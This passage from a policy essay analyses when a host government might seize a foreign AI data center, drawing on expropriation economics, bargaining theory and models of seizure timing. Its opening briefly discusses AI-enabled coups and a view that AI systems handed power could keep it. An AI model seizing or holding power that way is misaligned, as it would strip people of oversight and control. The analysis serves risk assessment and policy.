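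All three routes assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the areas that matter for taking power. Current models may have reached that level in parts of cyber offense, but nobody has publicly shown that they have reached it in military strategy or in running a government. A plotter would also have to trust the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that someone who let AI systems seize power for them would make it very easy for those systems to keep it. That danger would be greater with a captured model, because its original owner chose how to train it.

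Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that include sharing the most advanced systems with several parties and having governments buy critical AI from more than one supplier. Both would make a single captured site less useful, because the rest of the government would still have comparable AI.

### What a decisive use requires

Each of these uses depends on the same five conditions, although some are much harder to meet for one use than for another.

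| Condition | Network attack | Research lead | Domestic takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable weights, or a good enough open model | A model with strong cyber skills and no safeguards | The best model available, ideally with its training code | A model the plotters can trust |
| Enough computing power | A small part of a large site | More than the strongest rival uses for the same purpose | Depends on how many people AI must replace |
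| Cooperative staff | A few operators | Researchers and engineers who know the system | Operators, and officials to carry out orders |
| A target that can't recover | Rare among organizations with backups | Rivals who can't catch up | Courts, army and public unable to reverse the takeover |
| Completion before others respond | Hours or days | Months | Days for the coup, much longer for the preparation |

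A seizer needs all five conditions to hold. If they were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, all five would hold about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, the chance would be about a third. These figures are illustrative, and the real conditions are linked. For example, a host government that kept the site's engineers would also be more likely to get readable weights and finish quickly.

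The hard parts of a network attack are finding a target that can't recover and getting a model without safeguards, and neither depends on how quickly the hardware ages. The data center's decline matters most for gaining a research lead, which takes months and depends on staying ahead of rivals who are adding chips. The data center may be irrelevant to a domestic takeover.

Staff could decide the outcome of a short occupation. Over several years a seizer can train replacements, but over a month it has only the people it brought and those who stayed. Even an unhindered team can take time to resume work. After OpenAI shut down its training service and restored it on July 20 with new restrictions, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams reorganized their work. A seizer's engineers would be working in an unfamiliar system, possibly one its owner had tried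 to disable.

The seizer also has to finish before others respond. The owner could withdraw decryption keys or cut remote services within minutes if it had prepared to, and utilities outside the seizer's control could cut the power. Other governments would probably take longer, since they would first have to agree on what had happened. Export controls would be the slowest response and would matter little, because a seizer who needs only a month doesn't need new chips.

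### Racing everyone else

A seizer with 5 percent of the world's computing power would compete with the holders of the other 95 percent. They aren't one team, so the fairest comparison is with the strongest of them. Suppose that developer has four times as much computing power as the seizer. If both used all of it for training with the same methods, the relationship Cunningham and colleagues use would put the larger developer 6.5 × ln 4, or about 9 points, ahead. That equals nearly eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. According to Situational Awareness, having the most computing power would probably still matter even after someone built AGI.

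The larger developer wouldn't normally put all its machines into one effort, because it also has to serve customers. If it used a quarter of them for training, the seizer could match it by using its whole site. Safety measures might also slow the developer. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power for that class of model fell by 59 percent. A seizer that ignored such precautions could keep going while its rivals paused.

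But the same episode suggests that the advantage might not last. OpenAI moved most of the idle computing power to other models in the same week, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. A developer that learned a rival had seized a large site could probably redirect its own machines just as fast to match the rival, if it was willing to disappoint customers. It could also lift its own restrictions, which would make the seizure dangerous in a different way.

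If self-sustaining acceleration did begin, Cunningham and colleagues expect that small differences in skill between developers could lead to large differences in power. A seizer with a small share of the world's chips would more likely lose, because it would have less computing power for experiments and for the agents running them. It could win only if it started earlier, had a much better method, or captured an unreleased model well ahead of everyone else's. It might start earlier if the leading developers agreed to slow down, since it wouldn't be part of the agreement.

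A seizer who wants to attack or disrupt doesn't need a better model than everyone else's. The model only has to be good enough to use against one target, while defenders have to protect all of theirs. But defenders have more computing power and can use similar models to find and fix weaknesses first, which is why the NCSC now wants organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

Several of the conditions depend on things outsiders can't check. Companies don't disclose whether their weights would stay encrypted after a seizure, so outsiders don't know whether a seizer would have a usable model on the first day. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that AI developers spend on running agents, which they would need to estimate the feedback better. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show how long an attack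 would go unnoticed on a defended network. There is also no record to show how quickly an owner or a foreign government would act after a seizure.

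## Whether a wasting asset deters seizure or hurries it

Between 1960 and 1985, governments of developing countries took over foreign mines, oil companies, banks and factories hundreds of times. Economists and political scientists studied when a government gains more by taking a foreign plant than by leaving the owner in place. Much of their work concerns support dependence, though they used other names for it.

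### What the host loses when the owner leaves

*A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1982; journal version 1984) models expropriation, a government's taking of private property, as a trade-off. A foreign company brings capital, such as machines and buildings, which the government can take. It also brings what Eaton and Gersovitz call managerial services, which include technical knowledge, organization and access to foreign markets. The country loses these services when the company leaves.

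Let K be the capital in use, H the managerial services and L the labor, which together produce output F(K, H, L). Let K₀ and H₀ be the parts that the host already owns. Foreigners earn r on each unit of capital and s on each unit of managerial services, and P is any further penalty. Rearranged slightly, the condition for the host to gain by expropriating is

r(K − K₀) + s(H − H₀) > F(K, H, L) − F(K, H₀, L) + P.

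The left side is what the host stops paying foreigners. The right side is the output it loses without their managers, plus the penalty.

Investors who foresee this put in only as much capital as the host would not seize, so in the simplest version of the model no host expropriates, though the threat keeps investment low. But Eaton and Gersovitz cite an estimate that governments took about a fifth of the value of foreign investment in developing countries between 1956 and 1972 without compensation. In a later version, a host learns how many capable managers it has only after foreigners have built a plant, and seizes the plant if it has enough. A Gulf government may have good reasons to train its own data center engineers, but doing so also reduces what it would lose by seizing a data center.

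A host can also gain from facing a larger penalty for expropriation. If investors compete with each other, the larger penalty attracts more investment and leaves the host richer. The reported Emirati promise to make G42 an American company would fit this logic, since it would make a later break with Washington more damaging for the Emirates.

For a data center, "managerial services" would include repairs, new chips and new models. The model covers a single period, so it has to be extended over time to be of much use in analyzing chips. Suppose a site produces 100 units of value a year with its suppliers' support, and the host lawfully receives 20 of them through taxes and power sales. After a seizure the host keeps everything, but the site produces only 65 units in the first year, and its output halves every year after that. The seized site yields 130 units in total. The host's cumulative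 lawful income would exceed that in the seventh year, as long as the owner keeps renewing the machines. If the seized site's output halved every three years instead, the seizure would yield 315 units, and the lawful income wouldn't overtake it until the sixteenth year. So the faster a seized site loses value, the sooner the host would be better off having left it alone. A ruler who doesn't expect to be in office in seven years might seize the site anyway.

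### The obsolescing bargain

The best-known theory of why host countries turn on investors is the "obsolescing bargain," a term from Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar of multinational companies. As Andersson (1989) summarizes it in *Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries*, bargaining power shifts to a poor country as it develops and as the company's investment becomes sunk, meaning the company can't recover the money by leaving. Before an oil company drills, it can take its capital elsewhere, so the host offers generous terms. Once the wells are producing, the company can't move them.

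Law firms now apply the same reasoning to AI. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) warns investors that a host has more leverage once they have built a campus than when it was competing to attract them, because the campus depends on one grid connection, one water system and one set of permits. The firm represents investors in disputes with hosts, so it benefits if they worry, but its point about immobility is hard to dispute.

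A host's leverage over a data center weakens with time because the chips have to be replaced. If 70 percent of Stargate UAE's $30 billion goes to computing equipment that the owner writes off over four years, and the rest to buildings and power systems that last 15, the owner's stake falls from $30 billion on opening day to $18.3 billion after two years and $6.6 billion after four, none of it in chips. At that point the host needs another $21 billion of equipment to keep the campus in business, and the supplier can walk away at little cost. The host's leverage therefore peaks when the chips arrive, and the supplier recovers much of its own as they age. An oil company regains leverage this way only if the field needs difficult new technology. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) mentions deepwater offshore drilling as a case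 where oil companies regained some of their power.

Kobrin tested the theory on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that bargaining power explained the relationship between companies and host countries, but that manufacturing lacked the built-in decline in the company's position found in mining and oil. Where technology kept changing and the factory belonged to a global production network, the bargain shifted very slowly, and the company's power could even grow. Data centers have both features. However, his study looked at how much of a subsidiary the parent company got to own, a milder matter than seizure, and a third of the subsidiaries were in Brazil and Mexico.

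### Which industries governments took

The pattern of outright seizures across industries fits the theory. Jodice (1980), in *Sources of change in Third World regimes for foreign direct investment, 1968–1976*, divided each industry's share of all takings by its share of foreign investment, so a high ratio means that an industry lost more than its size would predict. Among 494 takings that Kobrin had collected, the ratio was highest for mining and smelting, followed by petroleum, agriculture, public utilities, banking, trade, and finally manufacturing combined with everything else. Jodice's own sample of 508 takings produced a roughly similar ranking.

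Manufacturing was far from a minor target that governments overlooked. *Foreign direct investment and the risk of expropriation* puts it at about two thirds of the foreign investment in developing countries in 1978, against an eighth for the extractive industries. (By then governments had already nationalized most of the oil and mining companies, which makes the extractive share look smaller than it had been.)

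It is much less clear that technology protected individual firms. Picht and Stüven tested this in *Expropriation of foreign direct investments* (1991). If governments weighed national costs and benefits, those that took only selected firms should have avoided the ones whose technology they couldn't replace. Picht and Stüven found no such pattern. They concluded that companies gained little protection from using technology that would make expropriation costly for the host, and that a poor economy was the main cause of politically motivated takeovers.

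Politics also explains why a few governments carried out most expropriations. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, counted 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries from 1960 to 1985. An act could cover any number of firms in one industry, country and year, so the seizure of 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka counts once. Of more than 300 governments in those countries, 28 carried out 374 of the acts, or 63 percent. These 28 took foreign firms in every major sector, including manufacturing. Most had come to power by force, often in a former colony, and their leaders wanted to end the country's dependence on foreigners.

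The wasting-asset argument has a serious problem because it relies on the host's dependence to prevent seizure. A government that weighs its interests will see that it needs Nvidia and leave the site alone, but a nationalist government may see the same dependence as the reason to seize it. Kennedy adds that leaders who take power by force often regard their predecessors' contracts as illegitimate, which would apply to a data center lease as much as to an oil concession.

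In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor doubts that political instability itself has much effect on expropriation. When he tried to reproduce Jodice's finding that internal war predicted expropriation in 50 countries, using published versions of the same data, internal war explained only 6.5 percent of the variation. Economic trouble, measured by unstable export earnings, was a better predictor, and he suspects that it causes both the unrest and the takeovers. By this measure the Emirates is a safer host than most because it is rich, though a long war or a collapse in the oil price could make it less safe.

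I put more weight on the industry pattern than on any of the statistical models, which rest on small samples and disagree with each other. It is a judgment call whether a data center belongs with the factories or the oil fields. Its technology changes faster than any factory's did, but governments increasingly talk about it the way they used to talk about oil.

### Reasons to move early

So far, aging has counted against seizure. For a host that has already decided to seize, it is a reason to hurry.

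Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) argues that a state has a reason to fight before a window of advantage closes, and that leaders often exaggerate how fast it is closing. Japan in 1941 is the classic example. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off its oil that summer, when its navy had reserves for perhaps two years, and in December it went to war to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Chips create the same pressure to act before an advantage shrinks, but the parallel is only partial because Japan could capture a source of oil, whereas whoever seizes a data center gets a stock of machines without a supply of new ones.

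The timing of a seizure depends on deliveries. Suppose a site receives an equal shipment of chips every six months, and each new shipment has a total future value of 100. If that value has a one-year half-life, each shipment loses 29 percent of its remaining value between deliveries. The table compares seizing today, just after a delivery, with seizing six months later.

| Deliveries so far | Seize today | Wait, and the next delivery arrives | Wait, and it doesn't | Chance of delivery that makes waiting worthwhile |
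|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 171 | 71 | Above 29% |
| 2 | 171 | 221 | 121 | Above 50% |
| 4 | 256 | 281 | 181 | Above 75% |
| 8 | 320 | 326 | 226 | Above 94% |

If d is the time between deliveries, H the half-life and n the number of deliveries so far, the last column is

1 − 2^(−n × d / H).

A host with a new campus should wait unless it strongly doubts that the next shipment will arrive, because most of what it could seize hasn't been delivered yet. At a mature campus, each delivery does little more than replace what has aged away, so even a small doubt favors seizing now. After eight deliveries, the host should wait only if it is at least 94 percent confident that the next one will come. Slower aging makes the host more patient, and a three-year half-life lowers this threshold to 60 percent. Lawful income also makes waiting more attractive. If the host earned 20 units every six months,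 the threshold would fall from 94 to 74 percent.

Whatever the numbers, a host planning a seizure does best to wait until just after a large delivery. An announced supply cut removes the reason to wait, which makes licenses awkward to use as leverage. If Washington threatens to stop shipments because it suspects a host of planning a seizure, or of something less serious like leaking chips to China, the host may seize sooner. A threat works best if the host believes that good behavior will keep the chips coming.

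Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why bargaining can fail even when both sides would prefer to avoid a fight. If one side's position is about to weaken sharply, the other can't credibly promise to keep treating it well afterwards, and may not be able to compensate it enough in advance.

For the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, the earlier estimate put an upper limit of $6.9 billion on what a seizer could collect with a one-year half-life. Suppose that a seizure would cost the host $5 billion in lost business and other penalties. The host would gain $1.9 billion by seizing the site today, but in six months, with no new chips, the remaining value would be $4.9 billion and a seizure would no longer be profitable. To prevent the seizure, the owner would have to pay the host $1.9 billion now, which is nearly all the revenue the site would earn in those six months.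 The host would have little reason to accept a promise to pay later, since by then the owner would have no reason to keep it. But if the owner paid everything in advance, the host could take the money and seize the site anyway.

New deliveries every six months can deter seizure, because a host that seized the site would lose future shipments. But each delivery also restores the value of what the host could seize. The supplier can reduce this danger somewhat by sending smaller shipments more often. The effect is modest for a mature site, where quarterly deliveries of half the size would lower the peak value by only 8 percent.

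### Taking the machines offline

A host government may only want to deprive the owner of the computing power, or to threaten to. This takes no model weights, engineers or spare parts. A government that controls the grid connection can cut the power without entering the building, and turn it back on when it gets what it wants.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a host with a single-digit percentage share of world supply could do real harm, and they compare such a host to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The full 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would then account for just under 5 percent of that power, and its first gigawatt for less than 1 percent. The threat they describe would therefore require the whole campus, or several Gulf states acting together.

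The oil comparison understates the harm in one respect. If a producer shuts a well for six months, the oil is still in the ground, but an idle chip becomes obsolete as fast as one in use. A 100-megawatt site earning nearly $200 million a month would lose about $1 billion in revenue if it went dark for six months, assuming that revenue would otherwise halve every year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening such a site six months late costs its owner only $353 million. A late builder can usually put off buying the chips, but the owner of a dark site has already paid for them.

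In another respect the comparison overstates the harm, because the supply of computing power grows so quickly. If a share x of the world's total goes offline and the total doubles every T months, growth makes up the loss in

−T × log₂(1 − x) months.

Losing a 5 percent share would set the world back about 16 days at Epoch's faster growth rate and 22 days at the slower one. That seems much milder than an oil shock, although a sudden loss would hurt more in a shortage like the one in 2026, when customers could not find capacity elsewhere.

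The loss would hurt a single company much more than the United States as a whole. A developer with a third of its computing power on the site would need about four to six months of growth to recover, if it could keep expanding as fast as everyone else. In that time, its customers could leave and a rival could pull ahead. A host would therefore have more leverage over a particular American company than over the United States.

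This leverage shrinks as the owner and everyone else build elsewhere and the site's share of the world's computing power falls. The host can maintain it only by attracting new chips, which requires looking trustworthy. Using the threat even once would give every tenant a reason to put its next data center somewhere else. So the threat is probably most useful to a host that never carries it out, or to one that expects to lose the site's business anyway.

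### Costs that don't age with the chips

The chips' age affects some of the other penalties for seizure much more than others. It affects legal claims mostly through timing. Quinn Emanuel reports at least 2,608 international investment agreements in force, many of which protect foreign investors against expropriation without prompt and adequate compensation. Investors can bring their cases to an international tribunal instead of the host country's courts. Claims can also cover government actions short of physical seizure. When Peru responded to protests by revoking the decree behind a Canadian company's silver mine, a tribunal treated this as an indirect expropriation.

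The usual remedy under an investment treaty is money, so the owner probably won't get the data center back. Protection depends on the treaty's wording and on the nationality of the company that owns the asset, and an owner that restructures to gain coverage once a dispute is foreseeable risks losing its case. A treaty may do little to deter a seizer that needs the machines for only a few months, because any order to pay would come years later.

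Still, the compensation owed doesn't shrink as the seized chips age, because it normally reflects what the property was worth when the government took it. A government that seizes a data center just after a chip delivery gets the most valuable hardware but also owes the most. How much this deters seizure depends on whether the owner can collect. The Emirates has vast investments in the United States that courts could reach, while Iran has far less within their reach and a faction in a civil war has nothing.

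Aging increases lost investment more than any other cost of seizure. Andersson modeled two countries competing for the same foreign companies, each deciding whether to nationalize a fifth of the investment it received. When both taxed profits at 50 percent, a country that nationalized alone lost a tenth of the average project's pre-tax profit, while its rival gained 14 percent as companies moved there, so neither nationalized. When the tax rate was only 20 percent, each gained by nationalizing whatever the other did, and both did so. The inputs are invented, but the results suggest that a host already earning a good income from its data centers has less reason to seize them, particularly if investors can go to another country.

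Oil fields produce for decades after the foreign company leaves, but a data center needs new investment every few years, so foreign companies' decision about whether to invest again comes sooner and matters more. If the Emirates seized Stargate UAE, those companies could obviously turn to Saudi Arabia instead, unless investors concluded that the whole region was unsafe. Losing future investment would matter little to an invader, or to a government that had already given up on foreign business.

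A military response depends very little on the chips. Any seizure that endangered American staff could bring in the American forces based in the Emirates. An invader would be fighting the host and perhaps its allies from the first day, over territory worth far more than any data center on it. But the chips' age might affect whether the defenders destroy the site. An owner or an allied government that couldn't recover a campus full of new chips might decide to destroy it, and would lose much less by destroying one whose chips were four years old.
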